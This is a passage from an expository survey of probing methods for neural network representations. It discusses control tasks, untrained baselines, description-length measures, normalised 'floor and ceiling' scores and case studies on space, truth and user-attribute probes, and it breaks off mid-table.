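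A control task also has to match the shortcut it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from the model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they were using more than position. In another case, a control task exposed a false positive in probing for object colour.

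A reasonable objection to subtracting the control score is that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a trained prompt for the language model, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another of the paper's tests had ranked it best. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the control score comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the random tags equally well from any representation. In practice, the probe needs to recover the word from the vectors, and some models' vectors make this easier than others.

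### Baselines from untrained networks

Another approach keeps the real labels and randomises the model. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained MLP probes on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word while updating a running state. One LSTM kept its random initial weights. They compared it with trained LSTMs and with a lookup table that gives each word its commonest tag:

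| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | All probe training data | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained model | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Lookup table | 89.9 | 81.8 |

With all of the probe's training data, the untrained network scored within about three points of the best trained one and beat the lookup table. The untrained network had learned nothing, but its state at each word also contained information about neighbouring words, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had memorised combinations of words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from the state, and the untrained network did better than every trained model. With 1% of the data, the probe had seen too few combinations to memorise them. The untrained network's score fell below the lookup table's, while the best trained model lost only about two points.

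Sentence vectors give a similar result. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used random networks to combine pre-trained word vectors into sentence vectors, then trained linear classifiers on those vectors. Across ten standard tasks, the trained model InferSent beat the best random network by an average of only 1.7 points. On Conneau and colleagues' probing task for the tense of the main verb, a random LSTM scored 86.6%, InferSent 86.8%, and another trained model, SkipThought, 90.2%. InferSent's tense score is therefore almost no evidence that its training taught it to retain tense.

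Wieting and Kiela explain the strength of random networks with another result from Cover's 1965 paper, that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a space with many dimensions. In line with this, the random networks mostly improved as the researchers enlarged the vectors, up to 24,576 numbers. But the gap between random and trained networks was wider on some tasks that depend on word order. When the task was to detect whether two clauses had been swapped, the best random network scored 63.1% and the trained SkipThought network scored 68.9%.

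Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures how much the sentence model's training adds to probe accuracy. It does not isolate the probe's contribution, because the untrained network still passes on information from the input and, in these experiments, from trained word vectors. If a probe scores 97% on the trained model and 94% on the untrained one, that is good evidence that the tags can be decoded from both, but much weaker evidence that training made them decodable.

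### How much of the problem lies in the test data?

If recurring words are the problem, they can be removed from the test. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, audited 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe classifies a stretch of text or a pair of stretches from their vectors alone. For each, they counted the test items that a probe could get right by memorising the same item in training. Such items made up 97% of the test for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text, and 62% for grammatical relations in the same corpus, but 3% for one dataset of relations between nouns.

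The 97% is best read as an upper limit. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored 89.9% on the same corpus, and it should do at least as well as a probe that relies only on unambiguous memorized examples.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the memorisable items from the test sets and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On the remaining Penn Treebank tagging items, an MLP probe scored 84% on BERT and 49% on the copy, while a linear probe scored 83% and 25%. Accuracy fell more on the random copy than on BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets, so probes on random vectors had depended more on repeated items. But even after filtering, a linear probe scored 64% on BERT and 63% on the copy when deciding whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked.

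### The dispute over probe size

These results seem to favour small probes, which have less room to memorise, so more of the credit for a high score belongs to the representation. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did. Their more powerful probe, an MLP, often tagged names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as containing a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined signs of a plural with signs of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined separate features to make a distinction that the model itself may not make.

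Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. The lower a probe's held-out loss, the more information the vectors are guaranteed to contain, so they prefer the best-performing probe, whatever its size. They call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn to predict new labels only from information in the vectors. They also read the tagging errors differently, arguing that because the MLP was more accurate overall, a researcher who prefers the linear probe will misjudge the representation more often.

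They also object to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single tag, whereas real words can be ambiguous ("love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another). The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why that is desirable when learning a language involves memorising its words.

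Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Pimentel and colleagues are right if the question is whether a property is present. When a probe memorises words and succeeds on held-out sentences, its success shows that the vectors identify the words, and a word's identity carries much of the information about its tag. The same success is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues concede this, writing that a perfect probe reveals facts about language and not about the representation, and that researchers should instead find a rigorous measure of how easy the information is to extract. Probe size must also be limited when the question is whether the model uses the property, because very flexible mappings lead to the non-linear representation dilemma.

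### Counting the effort: minimum description length

Voita and Titov proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They imagine that Alice has all the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors are related to the labels in a simple way, she can use that relation to shorten the message. Otherwise, she has to send each label in full.

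With their "online code", Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure, then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on that block and so obtain identical weights.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
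4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i\in B_j} -\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_i\mid h_i)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it. As before, $h_i$ is a vector and $y_i$ its label. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

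The code is shorter when the probe learns from fewer examples. For example, 1,000 balanced yes/no labels might be sent in blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. On one set of vectors, the probe gives every correct answer a probability of 90% after only 100 examples. The first block takes 100 bits and each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of 237 bits. On another set of vectors, the probe is still at chance after 100 examples and reaches 90% only after 500, so the message takes 576 bits. A test at the end of training would give the two sets of vectors the same score.

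Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The labels would take about 5,100 kilobits without compression.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

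On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This can happen because a word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags, and their code is 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags.

In a second method, the "variational code", Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and more precise weights take more bits. Training then removes units that don't reduce the total code length. On the word vectors, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers, against 214 and 137 for random tags. The two codes agreed closely. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

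Code length also separates trained from untrained networks. In a larger part-of-speech dataset, ELMo's first layer gave 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192 kilobits, while a version with random weights above the word vectors gave 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone took 462 kilobits, so the random network accounts for more than half of the reduction in code length from the word vectors to the trained layer.

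Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that the method is necessary. They argue that, for a simple linear probe and a large dataset, the number of bits needed to describe the probe depends on its number of weights and the number of examples, which are the same for a trained and a random model. The difference in code length would then reflect only how well the probe fits, which an ordinary probe already measures. This argument relies on an approximation for large datasets and does not cover the MLPs that Voita and Titov used. However, Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered test sets show that ordinary accuracy can reveal a difference between the two models when the data is chosen carefully.

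### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and effort into one number, and their relative weight depends on the coding scheme. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) preferred to keep the two separate, arguing that either one alone leads to absurd results. The most accurate probe tells us about the sentence, for the reasons given above. Very simple probes tag parts of speech better from one-hot vectors than from BERT, even though a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position reserved for a given word and 0 everywhere else, contains only the word's identity.

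The procedure trains many probes of different complexity on each representation, either 100 linear probes or 50 MLPs, and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through the Pareto optimal probes is the representation's Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but the paper advises against reporting that number without the curve.

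For linear probes, complexity can be the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For any probe, it can be accuracy on the training set after shuffling the labels. A linear probe trained on 2,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each would have the maximum complexity by this measure, because it can fit any labels.

On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. *Pareto Probing* attributes this to the task, since a dictionary of training words already tags 86% of English test words correctly, which leaves BERT little room to show an advantage. The researchers therefore turned to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for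 fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, BERT was still slightly behind fastText, with 0.25 against 0.27.

### Properties a model has no reason to compute

Control tasks use labels that no model could have learned. A harder case is a property that a model could compute but has no apparent use for. An example is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two yes/no features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If the vector contains only the two features, no flat boundary can separate the true cases from the false ones, as in the earlier opposite-signs example.

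Experiments in 2024 nevertheless found that linear probes can read XORs of unrelated features from the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The data were true and false statements about where cities are, along with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". A linear probe on a middle layer predicted, with perfect or nearly perfect held-out accuracy, whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained a negation, but not both. This combination has no obvious use in predicting text. The probe still worked after the experimenter shifted the layer's vectors so that negation alone was no longer linearly readable.

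A partial replication on another model, which combined the name with the sentiment of a product review, found a weaker result. Probes for each feature exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. A flat boundary can classify three of the four combinations correctly even if the vectors don't represent the XOR, so 75% accuracy is not evidence that they do.

The experimenter also shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in LLaMA-2-13B to see whether any large network would give the same result. The shuffled network did not, which suggests that the XORs depend on something the model learned. But some probes on it scored well below 50%, and the discussion that followed attributed this to the small dataset. With roughly 2,400 training vectors of 5,120 numbers each, a linear probe could fit any labels. If the statements about India in the training portion happened to be mostly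 true, those left for testing were mostly false, because the full dataset was balanced. A probe that learned to label statements about India as true would then get most of the test ones wrong. A rerun with 10,000 texts was meant to avoid this, but there the shuffled network did badly even at retaining whether the second-to-last word was "true", so its failure on XORs is weak evidence about what training adds.

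XORs may be by-products. In another test, they were linearly readable after random ReLU networks processed artificial data, provided that the input contained redundant copies of each feature. A trained model might also compute many combinations early because some will be useful later. Neither explanation requires the model to use the particular XOR that a probe finds, and there are many to find, since 100 yes/no features have 4,950 pairwise XORs.

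A control task with random word labels wouldn't flag these probes, because the information is in the vectors in a linear form. XORs can also distort a probe for another feature. Suppose every training statement begins with "Bob:". Then "true" and "true XOR begins with Alice" have identical labels, and the probe may rely on both. When the statements begin with "Alice:", the XOR has the opposite value and pulls the probe towards the wrong answer. The effect was limited in LLaMA-2-13B, where a truth probe trained on one speaker's statements worked on the other's, probably because the vectors vary much less along the XOR directions than along those of the basic features. Truth probes transferred considerably worse from plain statements to negated ones.

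## How much of the score does the input already give away?

Adi and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict which of two words came first in a sentence, given the vectors of those two words and the average of the sentence's word vectors. The probe reached 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, although averaging discards word order.

Adi et al. (2017) trained a probe to predict which of two words comes first in a sentence, given the two word vectors and a sentence vector made by averaging word vectors. They suspected that the probe was relying on typical English word order rather than on the sentence vector. Training it on the two word vectors alone lowered accuracy by only about three points. They also shuffled the words of every sentence, which leaves the average unchanged but destroys the usual patterns of English, and accuracy fell to chance. They then tested sentence vectors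 from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input. The probe reached 91% on the largest of these, lost much of its accuracy without the sentence vector, and did about as well on shuffled sentences as on real ones.

Sentence length gave the opposite result. Averaged vectors had also predicted length surprisingly well, and they still did so, with slightly lower accuracy, after Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one. The vectors themselves contained information about length, because when the values in word vectors are centred near zero, averaging more of them cancels more out, so longer sentences have shorter average vectors.

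A control task would not have exposed the word-order result, because its random labels have no connection to the patterns of English. Finding this kind of shortcut requires testing a predictor on the real labels without giving it the representation.

### What a word's vector reveals about its neighbours

Many early studies gave the probe one word's vector at a time to prevent it from working out the grammar from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that this precaution may not work, because a word's vector also contains information about its neighbours. They trained small MLP probes to name a word's neighbours from its BERT vector, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes named the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two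 steps away and 14.7% for those three steps away. At layer 0, before BERT mixes in any context, accuracy was at most about 12%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. If so, a probe for grammatical relations may itself be working out the grammar from a compressed copy of the surrounding text. They argued that none of the usual baselines could rule this out. Control tasks test only memorisation. Layer 0 lacks information about the neighbours, so later layers should beat it even if the hypothesis is true. An untrained network does pass on that information, but a trained one might beat it just by compressing the information in a more useful way.

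The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why probes find parts of speech in BERT's lower layers and sentence-level grammar in its middle layers. This pattern could reflect which words each layer retains, since immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from layers 5 and 6.

This is a good reason not to conclude from a probe score that BERT contains something like a parse tree. But the hypothesis is almost impossible to reject, because a sentence's words and their order largely determine its grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubted that anyone could find a baseline to reject it without fully understanding the model. It is easier to measure how well a specified set of simple clues predicts the property without the model.

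### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, builds a scale for probe scores on this idea. The researcher first declares some restricted information $O$, such as the spelling of a name. The full input $I$ consists of $O$ and whatever additional evidence $X$ the model received. For a property $T$, the two reference points are

$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

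The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the best R-squared that any predictor could reach from the restricted information $O$, and the ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the best that any could reach from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. Because a model computes its representation from the input, a probe can beat the ceiling only through chance variation in the test data. A score at or below the floor is no evidence that the representation contains anything beyond $O$.

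The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

Suppose a model reads reports on a two-question quiz. Each report gives the mark for question 1 and a teacher's comment on question 2, and the probed property is the total mark. The two marks are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The comment points to the right mark in 90% of reports. Each mark has a variance of 0.25, so the total has a variance of 0.5.

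Seeing only the mark for question 1 leaves a variance of 0.25, so the floor is $1-0.25/0.5=0.5$. Reading the comment as well reduces the variance to $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so the ceiling is $1-0.09/0.5=0.82$ and the headroom is 0.32. A probe on the model's vectors with an R-squared of 0.6 recovers $(0.6-0.5)/0.32$, or 31% of the headroom, and most of the 0.6 could come from the printed mark.

Probes can recover similar shares of the headroom even when their raw scores are very different. *How High Is 0.6?* probes scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly the sequencing machine sampled each cell. The probe's R-squared was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sampling depth alone gave floors of 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 for both. The probe therefore recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second,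 a much smaller gap than the one between the raw scores.

With real data, researchers have to estimate both reference points. *How High Is 0.6?* estimates them by training several kinds of regressor on $O$ and on $I$ and scoring the selected one on held-out examples. In two simulated settings, the estimates were close to the exact values computed by numerical integration.

### How a score can fall when the representation has not got worse

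One of the two ways the quiz can lose its headroom is for the floor to rise almost to the ceiling. If question 1 is worth 10 marks and question 2 still only 1, the printed mark nearly determines the total. The floor rises to 0.990 and the ceiling is 0.996, so even a probe score of 0.99 gives no evidence of whether the model understood the comment. *How High Is 0.6?* calls this weak target sensitivity, because the property hardly depends on what the model has to infer.

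In weak identification, the evidence is too poor for anyone to infer the probe's target. If the marks are equal again but the comment is right only 55% of the time, the floor stays at 0.5 and the ceiling drops to 0.505. No probe can then do noticeably better than the printed mark, however good the model is.

In general, let $T=f(O,Z)$, where $Z$ is the hidden quantity. *How High Is 0.6?* proves a limit on the headroom for each case:

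$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Here $L(O)$ is the fastest rate at which $T$ can change with $Z$, and $M$ is the most that $T$ can vary with $Z$ while $O$ stays fixed. $I(X;Z\mid O)$ is the information about $Z$ that the additional evidence provides beyond $O$, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The headroom must be small if the property barely changes with $Z$ or if the additional evidence provides little information about $Z$ beyond $O$.

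The main experiment uses small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The model sees each study's reported effect $x_i$ and sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. It doesn't see the heterogeneity $\tau^2$, which is how much the true effects differ between studies, but needs it to weight the studies properly. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total precision, $\log\sum_i 1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, and the restricted information is the set of sampling variances. After training, the same model received much noisier studies:

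| | Familiar data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

On unfamiliar data, the probe's score fell by more than a third, and prediction error rose 12 to 15 times across most of the model sizes tested. These figures alone don't show that the representation broke down. The ceiling fell almost as far as the headroom did, because noisier effects reveal less about the heterogeneity, and the probe still recovered about four-fifths of what was available.

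Although the share stayed steady, the model's own answers were less accurate on the noisier data. Its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator told the true heterogeneity on familiar data, but more than twice the estimator's on the noisier data. Some of that gap was unavoidable because the model never sees the heterogeneity, but the probe score doesn't show how much.

### Probes of places

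*How High Is 0.6?* also computes floors for several well-known probes of language models. Each floor comes from an ordinary classifier trained on the probe's own training data, using n-grams (short runs of characters or words) and no language model. The n-grams of a text contain nearly everything in the text, so the floor measures how much such a classifier can learn from them with that training data. The headroom is what the language model adds through its computation or its knowledge of the world. Nobody knows the true ceiling for these tasks, so the paper sets it to 1.

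Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Llama-2's vectors. The table compares their scores for the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters with floors based on spelling:

| Places | Floor | Probe R-squared (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
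| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about its location, and some of the strings even name the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the world and US probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above what spelling alone predicts, so the model's representations clearly contain geographical knowledge beyond the spelling.

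For New York, by contrast, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score and is entirely above the smaller model's. The largest model did relatively well there, perhaps just because larger models make better use of the boroughs and numbers that New York names often contain. Based on this result, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

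A probe can beat the spelling floor even if the model has no map. As Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out, the model might only have a separate feature for each country. A probe could then learn from the labels where each country is and place every town at its country's centre. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, which is 50% for random predictions. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% on the omitted countries. When they left out New York boroughs instead, it rose from 26% to 43%.

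The probes usually placed an omitted country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

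### Probes of truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. On most of its datasets, a classifier that uses only the wording scores close to chance, so a probe that does well must be using information beyond the wording. The exceptions are the datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The wording alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy on these, so a high probe score is little evidence that the model represents truth.

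Testing a probe on a different kind of statement from the one it was trained on is more informative, because most wording clues don't carry over. When *How High Is 0.6?* trained its text classifier on both kinds of number statement and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%.

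In both of these successes, the training data included opposite forms of the same statement. When the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" ones, the text classifier got every answer wrong because the clues had reversed. The probes scored 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. They scored 75% and 37% when trained on city statements without negations and tested on negated ones. The strong evidence for a general truth direction therefore comes from probes whose training data kept them from relying on one form of wording.

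Computing truth could plausibly help a model predict text, unlike computing the arbitrary XORs that linear probes can find. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so telling them apart helps predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, then, over much longer training, learned to separate true from false linearly.

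### Probes of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the vectors of a Llama-2 chatbot. The best validation accuracies were 94% to 98%, and they concluded that the chatbot has an internal "user model". However, a classifier using only the words of the conversations scores 92% to 98%, and each of the four probe scores lies within the text classifier's confidence interval for that attribute. A second set of probes, trained for steering the chatbot, scored 91% to 96%, below the text classifier on every attribute.

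This is almost inevitable because of how the conversations were written. Chen and colleagues had language models role-play the users, and the prompt for male users included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". Some clues were also specific to the model that wrote the conversation. When *How High Is 0.6?* trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

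Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not merely picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. But accuracy can also rise with depth if the layers make clues from the wording easier for a linear probe to read, so the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. Shifting the vectors along the probes' directions did change the chatbot's answers, which is a separate kind of evidence about whether the model uses the information.

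### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score from a probe score can understate what a representation adds. Hewitt illustrates this with part-of-speech tagging in a four-word sentence where three words have their usual tag and one, "record", does not. A baseline given each word in isolation scores 75%. If a representation contains the correct tag for words with an unusual tag and zeros for all the others, a probe on it scores 25%. That is 50 points below the baseline, although the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

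Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline and representation together, then compares them. In Hewitt's example, the combined probe gets 100%, a gain of 25 points. In terms of usable information, the gain is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R)$$

Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity explains why ELMo's first layer does better than its second in part-of-speech tagging. This method could test that suggestion by using ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. Conditioning on those vectors cut the difference between the layers roughly in half, so word identity explained only part of it. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked remained accessible much deeper into the network than ordinary comparisons had indicated.

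The normalised score $U$ has the same weakness as simple subtraction. For Hewitt's imaginary representation, it would be $(0.25-0.75)/(1-0.75)=-2$. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore defines a conditional version, in which the probe sees both $O$ and the representation:

$$U_{\text{cond}} = \frac{R^2_{O,\,\text{rep}}-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

In the example, using accuracy in place of R-squared, this gives $(1-0.75)/(1-0.75)=1$. With ideal predictors, the conditional score is never lower than $U$, and the two are equal when the representation keeps everything relevant in $O$. So a negative $U$ doesn't prove that a representation adds nothing. For example, Llama-2's vectors for New York places could have lost some spelling clues while adding information about the city. A conditional probe would be a better test of this.

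Conditional probing, in turn, does not show how large the gain could be. In the meta-analysis experiment with linear decoders, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 on familiar data to 0.31 on noisier data, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives about 0.95 in both cases, so the drop in gain alone would misleadingly suggest that the representation had become half as useful.

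### Testing on new data

A baseline covers only the clues the researcher thought to include, and data from a new source can reveal others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed seven embedding models for the language proficiency of essay writers, from beginner to advanced. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections. Their baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. They scored predictions with a kappa statistic, which counts large errors more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

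| Average score | Same collections | Collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

When the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, the probes seemed to find much more than the baseline did, but most of that advantage disappeared on an unseen collection. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features specific to each collection, such as its language and essay topics. These features would have been useful because the mix of levels differed between collections. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at one of two adjacent levels, while one English collection had no beginners. A probe that only recognised the collection could therefore narrow down the level considerably. A baseline that included the name of the collection would probably have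 revealed this without any new data.

The fall in the raw score overstates the problem, however, because the baseline fell too. Collections use different raters and methods, so the labels in a new one may be harder to predict, as with the noisier studies in the meta-analysis. Some probes also did better than the average suggests. The best reached 0.52 on unseen collections, although that was the highest score from many combinations of model, layer and probe. The results are good evidence against a measure of language level that transfers easily to new collections, but they don't show that the vectors lack the relevant information.

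### Who chooses the floor and the ceiling?

The normalised score depends on which information the researcher counts as restricted. In a model trained on the board game Othello, adding more detailed summaries of the moves to the floor lowered a linear probe's share of the headroom from 33% to −30%. But in a chemistry model, four increasingly detailed floors lowered the share for one molecular energy only from 71% to 69%. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting a series of floors if no single choice is obvious.

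For text, there is no obvious point at which to stop strengthening the floor. If the floor could use another language model, it might predict the property as well as the probe does, and the headroom would disappear. This would show that two models can do the same thing, not that the text gives the answer away. A text floor therefore has to limit its classifier's knowledge and computation as well as the information it receives, so choosing a floor is much like choosing a probe family.

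Other recent papers use several simple baselines and compare the probe with the strongest:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports how many points the best probe gains over the majority class or a classifier that sees the prompt's words, length and subject area, whichever is stronger.
- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four text-only classifiers, of which the best used sequences of three to five characters.
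- *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about a text's authorship, adds the average of the model's input embeddings. This baseline includes what the model knows about individual words before any layer has processed them.

Simple text features don't always explain a probe's success. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier trained on word statistics from synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

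A poorly trained classifier can also set the floor too low, making the probe look better. The ceiling causes errors in both directions. Setting it to 1 can only lower a positive share. If ambiguous place names made an R-squared above 0.95 impossible for world coordinates, the larger Llama-2 model would have recovered 88% of the headroom instead of 77%. When the floor is close to 1, little headroom remains, so small differences produce large normalised scores. One of the probes for a user's education had a normalised score of −1.17, although it was only four points below the text classifier.

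An estimated ceiling is more likely to be too low than too high, and a ceiling that is too low inflates the share of the headroom that a probe appears to recover. For the meta-analysis model on familiar data, the exact ceiling was 0.82, but the best linear decoder reached only 0.63 using features computed from the input. A linear probe recovered 95% of the headroom measured against this linear ceiling, while the best probe of any kind recovered 78% measured against the exact one.

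## Does a high score mean the property is kept separate from others?

A probe can score far above a reasonable baseline and still respond to properties other than its target. For example, a probe for how a restaurant reviewer felt about the service might also give a higher output when the reviewer liked the food.

Researchers call a property "entangled" in two different situations. In the first, the representation contains the property but a simple probe can't read it, so accuracy is low. In the second, a probe reads the property easily, possibly with perfect accuracy, but its output also changes with another property.

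### Perfect accuracy from mixed signals

Take two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a representation made of two neurons:

$$n_1=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}$$

This is the pair $(a,b)$ rotated by 45 degrees. A linear probe recovers $a$ exactly as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(n_2-n_1)/\sqrt2$, so it scores 100% on both. But neither neuron alone is enough to recover either property. The second neuron is zero whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, which happens half the time. Someone who sees only that neuron must guess $a$ in those cases and can identify it in the rest, for an accuracy of 75%.

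In this example the neurons are mixed but the probe's score is clean, because changing $b$ doesn't affect it. The score itself can also be mixed, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a target property $T$ and a nuisance $N$, another property that may be correlated with the target. Both are 0 or 1. One probe outputs $T$ and another outputs $T+\alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $\alpha=0.8$:

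| Target | Nuisance | Score $T$ | Score $T+0.8N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
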